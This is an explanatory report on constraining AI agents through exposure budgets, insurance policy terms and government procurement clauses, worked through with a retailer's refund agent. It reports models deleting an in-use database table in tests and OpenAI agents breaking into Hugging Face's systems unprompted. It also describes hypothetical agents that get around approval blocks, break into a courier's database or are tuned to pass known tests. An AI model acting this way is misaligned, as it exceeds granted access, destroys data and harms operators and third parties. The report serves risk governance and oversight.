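*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) implements a budget as software between the agent and its tools. The agent can only propose actions. The software assigns each action to one of seven classes, and each class has a safe default, a less risky action that replaces the original if the agent lacks the budget for it.

| Class | Example | Safe default |
|---|---|---|
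| Read only | Look up an order | The action itself |
| Add information | Save an internal note | The action itself |
| Small payment | Issue a coupon below a fixed cap | The action itself |
| Change information | Update an address | Show the change without making it |
| Destroy information | Delete an account | Record the proposal |
| Large payment | Issue a refund above the cap | Draft it for a person to approve |
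| Commit to an outsider | Email a customer | Pass it to a person |

A payment that also commits the company to an outside party belongs in the last class, because the company may not be able to get out of the commitment even by paying. The cap that separates small payments from large ones doesn't change with the remaining budget, so a company with a generous budget can't reclassify large refunds as small.

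For the four riskier classes, the software makes a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than its safe default, and deducts that amount from a reserve before the action happens. If the agent has a reserve of 1,000 units, a refund that needs 400 goes ahead and leaves 600. Deleting an account needs 700, which is more than remains, so the software only records the proposal. The software does not return the 400 units if the refund turns out to be correct, so the agent may run out of reserve even if nothing goes wrong.

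In return, the company gets a guarantee that total losses will probably stay within the reserve, provided that each estimate is cautious enough. The more actions draw on the reserve, the more cautious each estimate must be. To be 95% sure that losses from 100 actions will stay within the reserve, the company can allow each estimate only a 0.05% chance of being too low. If all 550 of the retailer's daily refunds drew on the reserve, that limit would fall to about 0.009%. By the 3/n shortcut, the company would need about 33,000 trials without an underestimate to show that its estimates were that reliable.

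A companion paper, Chen (2026), *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, shows how to stop an agent from using less of its budget by splitting a payment. The charge for each payment depends on the running total, so the total charge is the same however the agent divides the money. In one of Chen's examples, the first $50 uses no reserve and every further dollar uses 1.5 units. A single $500 refund uses 675 units. Ten $50 coupons also use 675 units, because the first uses none and the other nine use 75 each.

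If the reserve were 500 units, though, seven coupons would still go out before it ran short. Chen proposes pricing the whole group before releasing any of it, which works only if the software can recognise the ten coupons as a group. The charges also add up only across the payments that the contract groups together, such as one customer's payments over a month. If a customer has two accounts, the second has its own total, starting from zero, unless the contract links them.

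### Why one reserve does not suit every job

Chen measured the reserve needed to release half of an agent's authority, defined as its proposed actions weighted by risk. This was 289 units for simulated refunds, 576 for recorded retail work, 1,014 for recorded airline work and 6,457 for a database, a 22-fold range. The reserve was larger where the worst action was harder to undo. A company can limit a refund in advance, and reversing an airline booking takes other companies' help, but nobody can recover a deleted database table without a backup.

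The 22-fold figure comes from these four tests and may not hold for the industries they resemble. The refund test had only five scenarios, and the retail and airline tests used 30 recorded conversations each. In the paper's results table, the database agent needed 6,457 units to reach 50%. In one passage, the figure is more than 8,000, but the table is probably right because the same passage has the agent already at 55% at that level.

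The database results also show a danger in relying on a reserve alone. Raising the reserve from 6,250 to 6,500 units made it just large enough to cover deleting a table. As a result, the share of runs with a destructive action rose from zero to 53%, and the average loss rose from $227 to $947. The guarantee still held, because it only limits losses to the reserve. A company that cannot tolerate a particular action should exclude it from the agent's operating envelope, whatever the size of the reserve.

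The choice of model mattered too. In a live test with three models, a reserve of 500 units prevented all the losses that had occurred without the controls. With a reserve of 6,500, two OpenAI models in all five attempts deleted a table that was still in use, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. Replacing the model is therefore also a material change for the reserve.

### Fifty purchasing agents

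The budgets described so far each cover one agent or a few. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent buys for one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, and the company is willing to risk $250,000 in a day. In the simulation, an alert about rising prices gives every agent a good reason to buy at once.

Every order was within its agent's limit, yet the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. The total averaged about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. It rose to 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or about $12 million, with 1,000. The multiples grew mostly because the tolerance stayed the same as agents were added, so 20 times as many agents produced 20 times the total.

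Dividing the tolerance equally among the agents would prevent 50 orders of $50,000 from adding up to $2.5 million, but it would allow each agent to risk only $5,000. In the simulation, that covers an order of about $9,600, which is less than the typical $15,000 order. Most agents would be unable to do their jobs even on an ordinary day, when few of them are buying.

Agents draw on a shared budget as they need it. The simulated company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, but the budget deducts 52% of the value, which the actual loss exceeds only one time in 20. Once deductions reach the company's loss tolerance of $250,000, the next order has to wait. None of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss was about $120,000, or 0.48 times the tolerance, regardless of the number of agents. The average loss was this far below the tolerance because the company loses about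 25 cents for every 52 cents deducted.

An emergency stop that waits for losses to appear works less well. It kept the total to 1.03 times the tolerance when the company saw losses immediately. When the company saw them only after a delay as long as the buying rush, the total reached 2.2 times the tolerance, because the agents had already placed the orders.

Under the shared budget, only 14% of the orders in the rush went through, and some of the rest may have been good purchases. Ordinary orders then also had to wait for the next period. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra orders restored 93% of the business after the rush and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted.

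The deductions can also be wrong for all the agents at once. If the event that triggers the rush also makes orders harder to cancel, the company might recover 25% of their value instead of 75%. It would then lose 75 cents for every 52 cents it set aside. In this version, 59% of runs exceeded the tolerance while the budget still showed the company as safe. A company that fears such an event needs to base its deductions on what it could recover in a crisis.

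The simulation's numbers are invented, but agents do seem to act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined public records of 165 customer-service tasks that agents had attempted at least three times each. The task largely determined which outside action an agent took, so agents that see the same price alert or misleading message may well make the same mistake.

### Holding money until the job is done

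*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which controls when money moves. A neutral account holds the agent's fee until somebody confirms that the work is done. If the agent must handle the customer's own money, an underwriter can assess the job first, charge a premium and require the agent's provider to put up collateral. If the provider refuses, the customer can still go ahead without cover.

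In a simulation of 5,000 jobs, the standard reduced customers' losses by 61% when the underwriter set premiums equal to its expected losses, but the underwriter became insolvent. As its margin rose to 100%, fewer customers bought cover and the reduction fell to 24%. Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating risk is harder than moving the money.

Xu and colleagues criticise this type of pricing because the charge for the database update would be about $3,732, less than the expected loss of $6,453. The criticism may be too harsh, since the underwriter would also hold collateral that covers part of the loss. But jobs in the simulation fail independently of each other, and an underwriter cannot prepare for thousands of them failing together by adding a margin to individual jobs.

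### Why more policyholders do not help

Insurance normally becomes safer as it covers more customers, because one customer's bad year has less effect on the total. Suppose each retailer's claims average $1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $10,000. The standard deviation of the average claim per retailer is $1,000 across 100 retailers, but only $100 across 10,000.

Accumulation risk breaks this pattern. Xu and colleagues add a shared failure, such as a faulty model update, that happens with probability q and affects every policyholder. Let m be the average claim in a year without the failure and M the average in a year with it. The variance of the average claim, the square of the standard deviation, then has two parts. One comes from the policyholders' separate bad luck and shrinks towards zero as their number grows. The other comes from whether the shared failure happens, and it stays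 the same however many policyholders there are:

variance of the average claim → q(1 − q)(M − m)²

If the failure has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost each retailer $50,000, the square root of the formula is about $4,900. The average claim therefore varies by roughly that much whether the insurer has 10,000 customers or ten million.

With 100,000 customers who each pay $2,000, the insurer collects $200 million a year. In an ordinary year it pays $100 million in claims and looks profitable. In the year of the shared failure it owes $5 billion, which is $4.8 billion more than that year's premiums. Saving that much would take 48 years of $100 million surpluses, and the failure has a 38% chance of happening before then. Doubling the number of customers would double both the premiums and the $5 billion, but leave the chance of ruin at 1% a year.

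Spreading customers across different models helps. If four models each served a quarter of the retailers and failed independently, the variation would halve to about $2,400. The chance of at least one failure would be about four times as high, but each failure would affect only a quarter of the customers. In practice, however, three developers have most of the market, and one successful trick might work on several of their models.

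Nobody knows q or M with any confidence. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) notes that there are no records of AI catastrophes to show how strongly losses move together, and suggests using cloud outages, attacks through widely used software and faulty model releases as substitutes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a shared failure may happen without an outside event to give warning, and that the damage may have no obvious scale. It also cites Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price a failure that spreads from an AI provider to many customers. Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk is low today, or manageable by excluding shared failures from policies, but expect this to change quickly as companies come to depend on the same few models.

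An insurer can reduce M without knowing q by requiring exposure budgets. The $50,000 is the most that each retailer could lose in a day under the budget described earlier, if it noticed the fault by evening. A budget of $40,000 would still leave room for a normal day's $33,000 of refunds and would cut the insurer's bill for a shared failure from $5 billion to $4 billion. Separate software that a faulty model cannot change must enforce the budget, or the same update could disable it for every retailer.

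## Writing the limit into an insurance policy

An insurer that has seen the refund agent's test results can refuse to cover the agent, exclude AI losses from the retailer's ordinary policies, cover the agent on conditions, cap what it will pay, or charge more. Only a condition can require a person to approve refunds above $500. The other choices affect the agent's autonomy indirectly, by changing how much the retailer loses when something goes wrong.

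### Refusing the risk

Armilla, a specialist that sells AI insurance backed by underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market, avoids anything related to medical diagnostics or mental health, Newsmax reports. Testudo, another specialist, turns away companies that develop generative AI, sell it as a service, or modify a general model to build a particular product. Its reason is that traditional technology policies already cover them, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", a trade association of American insurance agents.

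If an insurer refuses cover, the company bears the whole of any loss. The refusal stops a deployment only if someone else, such as a hospital buying the product, requires insurance. Otherwise, a company with enough money can go ahead.

Good test results won't help an applicant if the insurer avoids its whole category. Such a refusal is still less fixed than a legal limit. Armilla could start covering mental health apps at any time, and a competitor may cover them already, but AI therapy would remain unlawful in Illinois even if an insurer covered it.

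### Excluding generative AI

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that insurers across the United States use. In January 2026 it introduced three generative AI exclusions for commercial general liability insurance, which most businesses buy to cover claims by the public. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when the harm arises from generative AI. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the separate cover for products and completed work.

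Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe to keep, and the heater sets fire to her kitchen. If the retailer's policy includes CG 40 47, the insurer can refuse to pay her claim. If it includes only CG 40 48, the policy still covers property damage. None of the forms affects a refund the agent pays by mistake, because general liability insurance does not cover the retailer's own financial losses.

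The forms define generative AI as a trained system with "the ability to create content or responses". Trout and colleagues point out that this definition does not distinguish programs that return content and wait from agents that make plans and act on them. The refund agent and a program that drafts product descriptions both count as generative AI.

The definition also makes human approval irrelevant. Even if an employee had read and approved the message about the heater, it would still have come from generative AI, and the insurer could still refuse the claim. The retailer can keep its cover only by not using generative AI for the task. An exclusion is therefore a poor way to limit autonomy, since a company that supervises its agent closely loses as much cover as one that doesn't supervise it.

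The CG 40 47 exclusion may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor in a loss, or when a vendor used it, according to Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply.

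The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for three other kinds of policy: directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary liability. The exclusion, quoted in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to insurers at Lloyd's, sets out an absolute exclusion that opens the same way and then lists promises made by a chatbot, failure to spot content that somebody else made with AI, and inadequate training or procedures for AI. A company that had to honour a refund policy its chatbot invented, as Air Canada did, could not recover the cost under a policy with this exclusion.

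When an insurer relies on an exclusion, the policyholder can dispute its meaning. American courts require clear language in exclusions and interpret them narrowly, in favour of cover, as the law firm Jones Day (2026) explains. It is unclear how they will interpret the AI exclusions. There was still no leading case in July 2026, according to the lawyer Alana McMullin in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

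Trout and colleagues favour a narrower exclusion for losses caused by a failure at the company supplying the underlying model. This would protect insurers against accumulation risk and leave the retailer covered for its own agent's mistakes. But applying the exclusion requires working out whether a false statement came from the model itself or from the way the retailer set it up, which is often impossible without good technical logs. Whether the retailer gets paid could therefore depend on the logs it keeps.

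### How many policies exclude AI

Insurers have filed these exclusions quickly. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 state-level records by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

A record in force means that an insurer may use the exclusion in that state, but a customer's policy may not include it. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* describes filing as a way to keep an exclusion available for underwriters to apply case by case. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

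Erin Kenneally claims in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that many companies have already lost their AI cover. That may be right, but counts of exclusion filings can't prove it, and Kenneally's own company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI. The more certain danger is at renewal. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that an insurer that has filed an exclusion can add it then with little notice, which leaves the customer little time to find other cover.

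The exclusions may also apply to only part of a company's insurance. According to Big "I", about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limit of an ordinary policy. A retailer's first $1 million of liability cover could therefore include AI losses while the next $10 million excludes them.

Brokers dislike broad exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging cover, so it wants insurers to offer more. But its argument that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss seems sound. In the heater example, the manufacturer's fault, the retailer's handling of the recall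 and the agent's message all contributed to the fire.

### Policies that cover AI losses

A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses. The public terms are incomplete, and they describe what the insurer tests in more detail than what the agent may do on its own.

| Policy | Limit | What it covers | Testing or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Up to $50 million | Errors by AI models, for companies that build or use them | Unclear |
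| Armilla | $25 million in total | Liability when an AI application underperforms or makes errors | Independent certification of the system |
| AIUC's policy for ElevenLabs | Not in the announcement | Voice agents' actions, such as giving a customer wrong information | AIUC-1 certification, including 5,835 tests |
| Testudo | Unclear | Other people's losses from AI output, including injury, defamation and leaked data | No invasive audits |
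| Cowbell (from January 2027) | Unclear | Agents that exceed their authority or skip a required approval | Unclear |

The coverage limits are small for a large company. Trout and colleagues estimate that the biggest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much cover as the roughly $50 million now available.

The retailer should check whose losses a policy covers. *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (Thaler, 2025) reports that Armilla launched its product as liability cover. If the refund agent sends $6,000 to a fraudster, the retailer loses its own money and nobody has a claim against it, so it needs first-party cover.

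The trigger, the event that makes the insurer pay, matters just as much. Armilla describes its trigger as broad and based on underperformance. For the refund agent, the retailer and the insurer would have to agree on what normal performance is. If both expected the agent to get one refund in 1,000 wrong, the insurer could argue that a single wrong refund is not underperformance. The retailer can avoid this dispute by asking for a policy that covers each error or states the failure rate above which the insurer pays.

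The insurers also disagree about how closely to look before they sell a policy. Testudo promises to avoid time-consuming audits, so its cover is easier to buy, but it presumably learns less about how each customer supervises its agents. Armilla includes independent certification of the system with every policy. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make companies take particular safety steps to get certified. However, a certificate from January doesn't stop the retailer from switching off its approval step in March, so the insurer needs a condition in the policy to prevent that.

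### Making the approval step a condition

Few insurers have published wording that makes human review or a fixed scope of action a condition of cover for an AI agent. The public descriptions of the policies above don't mention any requirement that a person approve particular actions before the insurer will pay. Cowbell's mentions approval, but in a different role.

Some insurers already set related terms, requiring policyholders to disclose how they use and govern AI as a condition of cover. Ropes & Gray point out that poor governance can then affect whether the insurer pays, as well as the price of cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, describe additions to policies that restore AI cover under specific conditions. Hopkins suggests that application forms include questions about who will check the AI's output and what their qualifications are. An insurer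 could turn the applicant's planned oversight into a promise by writing it into the contract.

For the refund agent, a workable condition might require an employee to see and approve each refund above $500 before the agent sends it. All refunds to the same customer within, say, 30 days should count together toward that limit, to catch split payments. The condition should specify what record proves the approval and what happens if the approval system fails. If it requires only that the retailer maintain "appropriate human oversight", nobody will know before a claim whether a weekly check of the log is enough.

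The insurer could instead limit the scope of the policy, for example by covering only refunds of up to $500 that a named agent sends to the customer's original payment card. An $800 refund would then not be covered, even if a person had approved it. This is simpler to apply, but it removes the retailer's reason to have a person review large refunds, since the insurer won't pay for them either way.

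Under an ordinary condition, an $800 refund that nobody approved gives the insurer a reason not to pay, but under Cowbell's policy, the same refund could be the insured event. Covering it makes sense if the agent got around a working approval step, because the retailer did what it promised, but makes less sense if the retailer switched the step off to save money. A good policy would specify which of these cases it covers.

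### What a broken condition does to a claim in Britain

Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, the effect of breaking a promise to an insurer can depend on the type of term. Suppose the retailer has promised that an employee will approve refunds above $500. During a busy week it turns the approval step off, and the agent pays an $800 refund to a fraudster. If the promise is a warranty, which is a strict promise about the risk, section 10 of the Act suspends the cover while the retailer is in breach, so the insurer doesn't have to pay for the $800. Once the retailer turns the step back on, its cover resumes for later losses. Before the Act, a breach of warranty ended the insurer's liability for good, even if the policyholder fixed it the next day.

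Under Section 11, the insurer can't use a breach of the term to avoid paying if the retailer shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened, in the circumstances in which it happened. For example, the approval step would never have applied to a single fraudulent $100 refund that the agent paid during the same week, so the insurer would still have to cover it.

Arguing that a tired employee would have approved the $800 refund anyway probably wouldn't help the retailer. The section's test is whether the breach could have increased the risk, and removing a check on large refunds plainly could.

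Section 11 does not apply to a term that defines the risk as a whole. An insurer could argue that a limit covering only refunds of up to $500 is such a term. If the insurer is right, section 11 would not help the retailer with an $800 refund. Insurers can also agree harsher terms with businesses, as long as the terms are clear and the insurer has done enough to draw attention to them before the contract begins.

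The Act deals separately with false answers on the application. Suppose the retailer carelessly told the insurer that employees approved every refund above $500, when the real threshold was $2,000. If the insurer charged a $30,000 premium but would have charged $40,000 had it known the real threshold, it may pay only three quarters of each claim, or $4,500 on a $6,000 loss. If it would have refused to sell the policy, it can cancel the policy from the start and return the premium. If the retailer lied deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy and keep the premium.

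### Capping the payout

An insurer willing to cover the agent may still want to limit its own losses. Some insurers use sub-limits, which cap payments for AI losses below the limit for the whole policy. The retailer might have $5 million of cover but only $250,000 for losses caused by AI.

The $250,000 sub-limit makes the retailer pay for any losses above that amount, which gives the retailer a reason to set its own limit on the agent. The sub-limit itself doesn't restrict what the agent can do. With the exposure budget of $50,000 a day described earlier, the agent would have to lose its whole budget five days in a row to use up the sub-limit, but without a budget it could do so in a couple of hours.

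The policy has to define what counts as one event, because one fault can cause thousands of losses. Suppose the policy also has a deductible, so the retailer bears the first $10,000 of losses from each event. In the fraud described earlier, the agent pays 550 refunds of $4,900 each. The insurer pays nothing if each refund is a separate event, because each loss is below the deductible, but it pays its full $250,000 if all 550 refunds count as one event.

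Stewarts say that such rules could make cover for rogue agents very valuable or worthless. Courts have traditionally asked whether losses happened close together in time and place. Billions of dollars once depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues note that this test works poorly for software, and suggest that the policy state what links losses into one event. The retailer's policy might, for instance, treat all losses from the same trick or the same faulty update as one event.

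### Charging more

The insurer's remaining choice is to accept the agent's autonomy and charge for it. Trout and colleagues offer a schematic formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a typical failure, probability is how often the agent fails, and exposure is how much the company uses it. Multiplied together, they give the expected loss. For the refund agent, take the average refund of $60, the failure bound of 0.1% and 200,000 refunds a year:

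$60 × 0.001 × 200,000 = $12,000

The three factors adjust this figure for the agent's design, its industry and accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues give no values for them, but illustrative factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.25 would raise the $12,000 to $27,000. Dividing that by 0.9 to leave a 10% margin gives a premium of $30,000, or 15 cents per refund.

The premium is very sensitive to the failure rate. It would fall to about $10,000 if the insurer used the best estimate of one failure in 3,002 instead of the failure bound. An insurer that uses the bound and then adds generous factors charges for the same uncertainty twice, and a retailer with good test results should ask whether its insurer does this.

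Thaler reports that Armilla says it can estimate how likely a model is to fail by examining the model, without years of claims data. Trout and colleagues also recommend this approach. They want insurers to measure exposure by how much a company uses its agents, because revenue is a crude guide. Under that measure, if the retailer's refunds doubled after a bad Christmas, its premium would double.

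One weakness of the formula is that it ties the charge for accumulation risk to the agent's failure rate. In the example, the loading of 1.25 adds $5,400 before the margin. If better testing cut the agent's failure rate by 90%, the loading would add only $540, although a faulty update from the model's supplier would be as likely as before. A separate charge for shared failures would be more accurate than a multiplier.

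A premium limits autonomy only if it changes with the amount of autonomy. In this example, the factors and margin turn each dollar of expected loss into $2.50 of premium. If the insurer lowered the premium for every refund that a person reviews, a review would save the retailer 2.5 times as much as in the earlier calculation. The review threshold would fall from $5,000 to $2,000:

$4 ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 × 2.5) = $2,000

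With a flat annual premium, an extra review saves the retailer nothing until renewal, and perhaps not even then. Insurers could at least reward safeguards that are easy to confirm. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount would take $7,500 off the retailer's premium.

A higher premium is attractive to a company that wants certainty, because it gives the insurer no reason to refuse a claim. But paying $30,000 to insure an expected loss of $12,000 makes little sense if the losses are small and steady. The retailer would do better to pay for routine mistakes itself and buy a policy with a large deductible in case hundreds of refunds go wrong in one day.

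### Which policies would respond to the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being told to. The case is useful for comparing policies because the victim and the operator are in very different positions. Hugging Face contained the breach and Reuters found no reported damage, so the case may never lead to a disputed claim.

A victim in Hugging Face's position would turn first to its cyber policy. According to Stewarts, this could cover the investigation, data recovery and income lost while systems are down, and possibly claims by customers. Insurers widely exclude state-sponsored attacks but have not widely adopted AI exclusions that would affect such a victim.

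The operator's cyber policy is less promising. Stewarts explain that it might pay if it covers "system failure", but the operator would have to show that the definition includes an agent acting outside its systems. Errors and omissions insurance generally requires a wrongful act by the company, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent, so it is not enough that the agent "went rogue". General liability insurance might cover a claim by a stranger, depending on the legal grounds and whether the policy has an AI exclusion.

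Many policies also exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder. An agent that finds a weakness, breaks in and hides the evidence appears to act deliberately. Stewarts starts from the view that intent is a human state of mind, so an insurer should not treat the agent's conduct as the company's intentional wrongdoing. This argument seems strong when nobody at the company expected the attack, but it would be weaker if managers had watched the agent do the same thing in three earlier tests and carried on.

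The retailer could face a small version of the same problem. Suppose its refund agent can't confirm a delivery and breaks into a courier's database to look it up. The courier can probably claim on its own cyber policy. The retailer's liability policies may not cover what the agent did, and the first questions will be what access the retailer gave the agent and how it supervised the agent. A written operating envelope, with logs of its enforcement, would help the retailer show that it took reasonable care.

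### When the agent works as designed

Most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as a break-in or an attack that takes a server down, which leaves a gap that matters more for everyday agents. Reuters explains that an agent can lose a company money without such an event, because it is using access the company deliberately gave it.

If a fraudster steals an employee's password and uses it to send himself $6,000, that is unauthorised access, and the retailer can claim on its cyber policy. If he instead sends the refund agent a convincing story and a doctored photograph of a broken parcel, the agent may pay him the same amount. In that case the agent has made a bad decision using a payment tool it was allowed to use, without any break-in or software malfunction. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some insurers may classify a costly decision as a non-cyber event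 if the agent was acting as designed.

Giving an agent more permissions can therefore reduce a company's cyber cover without anyone changing the policy. If the agent is barred from paying more than $500 but gets around the block and pays $6,000, the retailer can argue that this was unauthorised access. Once the retailer raises the limit to $10,000, the same payment is authorised and the retailer can no longer make that argument. Anyone who raises an agent's limit should check the insurance at the same time.

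Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* sorts hypothetical errors by the policy they would probably fall under. An agent that leaks its login details to an outside service causes a cyber loss. An agent that misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person causes an errors and omissions loss. If two agents swap details about their owners' clients, the loss could fall under either policy. In these examples, the choice of policy depends more on the type of mistake than on the fact that an AI made it.

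*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, by the American law firm Fenwick, calls the resulting problem "gap risk". Each policy covers part of what an agent might do, and insurers narrow each one separately, so a company can have a loss that no policy covers. Armilla, which sells a policy to fill the gap, suggests that companies ask their brokers in writing who decides whether AI "caused" a loss. A large company can also use a captive, an insurer that it owns, to cover losses that its other policies exclude. The company still bears the risk itself, but in a more organised way.

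Crime insurance may be the retailer's best chance of having the $6,000 refund covered. The insurer Chubb lists it as a possible source of cover when an AI incident involves a fraudulent instruction. Payment could depend on the policy's wording, because a policy that covers money an employee sends after being deceived may not apply when the fraudster deceived only software. Before it lets the agent pay such sums alone, the retailer should ask its insurers about this exact case and request the answer as an amendment to the policy.

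## Writing the limit into a public tender or a company's contract

An insurer can refuse to pay when the retailer ignores a limit, but it usually has no contract with the company that built the refund agent. The retailer has that contract and can use it to require the company to build the approval step into the software, warn of changes to the model and stop the agent on request. The retailer needs to settle these terms before it signs, because it loses most of its bargaining power afterward.

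### From the first idea to the exit

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) sets out steps for American federal agencies to follow when buying AI. Agencies must follow this memorandum (M-25-22), issued by the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), for contracts they have put out to tender since 30 September 2025. Most of the steps would suit a private company too.

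An agency starts by defining the use. Staff who understand purchasing, security, privacy and law work together to identify the uses they can reasonably foresee. For example, a retailer that wants an agent for refunds may soon consider letting it pay compensation for late deliveries as well. If the team thinks of this early, it can test the agent on both tasks or rule the second one out.

The retailer should set the limit next, before it looks at products. M-25-22 has no separate step for this, but a buyer that skips it may end up with whatever the product's default settings allow. A tender that states the approval threshold and the daily total lets suppliers price the work of enforcing them and rules out products that can't do it.

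As evidence, agencies should ask for demonstrations in realistic conditions, and they must test the proposed products before choosing one, as far as is practicable. When an agency evaluates a system independently, it must use data it has defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. If the refund agent's supplier had seen the retailer's 3,000 test requests, it could have adjusted the agent to pass them all, and the tests would not support the failure bound of 0.1%.

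The contract must let the agency keep evaluating the system, for example every quarter. But Vought only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet a performance standard before release, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. Agencies also need only consider requiring notice of new features. For an agent that makes payments, these optional terms matter at least as much as the compulsory ones. A retailer that tested every quarter but received no notice of changes could let a faulty version handle about 50,000 refunds before the next test.

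Agencies should also decide in advance what would make them stop using the system, such as higher costs or worse performance, and they must include terms that keep them from depending on one vendor. Such dependence weakens a limit on autonomy. For example, a retailer that can't export its records or switch products will struggle to insist on a lower threshold when the supplier objects.

### Human oversight of high-impact uses

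A second memorandum, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers how agencies use AI, whether they bought it or built it. Its rules are strictest for "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety, such as whether someone gets housing or credit.

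An agency can't avoid these rules by having an employee sign each decision, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. This is sensible, since the AI's output is still the main basis for the decision if the employee approves nearly everything it proposes.

M-25-21 requires an agency to test a high-impact AI system before deployment, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. The agency must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. M-25-21 doesn't list the actions that need a person's approval, but it gives an example of one that can't wait for it, an automatic safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm. The agency has to oversee such a mechanism in another way.

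An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate the decision, and must confirm the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary, as far as the law and government policy allow.

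An agency can use test results to request a waiver on the first ground. Suppose it showed that its benefits agent wrongly refused 2% of eligible applicants, and that the rate rose to 4% when employees checked the agent's work, because they overruled correct approvals. The agency could argue that the check made applicants worse off. The human oversight rule is therefore partly trust-based, although the officer has to justify each waiver in writing.

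Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. If any other high-impact use doesn't meet the minimum practices and has no waiver, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

M-25-21 also defines "significant modification" in a way that private buyers could copy. It is a change to the system, or to how people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. This is close to the idea of a material change, and it applies when a buyer gives an existing agent a new task as well as when a supplier installs a new model.

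### The federal clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, has a standard clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind most agents. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA plans a formal regulation, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and will receive or produce government data.

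The model must give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". This requirement doesn't oblige an agency to use those means and sets no dollar threshold for human approval. An agency that wants a person to approve payments above $5,000 still has to say so in its order.

If the product takes a series of agentic steps, it must provide an audit trail and a summary of the steps it records. MeriTalk notes that the summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning, which matters less in a payment dispute than the record of what the agent did.

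The clause requires the supplier to give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The supplier has seven days to report a change that materially weakens safety guardrails or performance, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. If that period starts after the change, as it did in GSA's first draft, an agent that makes payments as often as the retailer's could make 3,850 of them before the buyer learned of the change.

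Even 30 days may be too short to collect fresh evidence. The retailer would receive about 16,500 refund requests in that time, but if 0.3% exceeded $1,000, only about 50 would be large. It should therefore keep a private set of large requests for testing each new version.

Many suppliers build on another company's model, so they may not control these changes, but they remain responsible under the clause. Legal 500 advises them to get that company to accept matching duties, since they can't report changes they haven't been told about. A private buyer should ask to see those terms.

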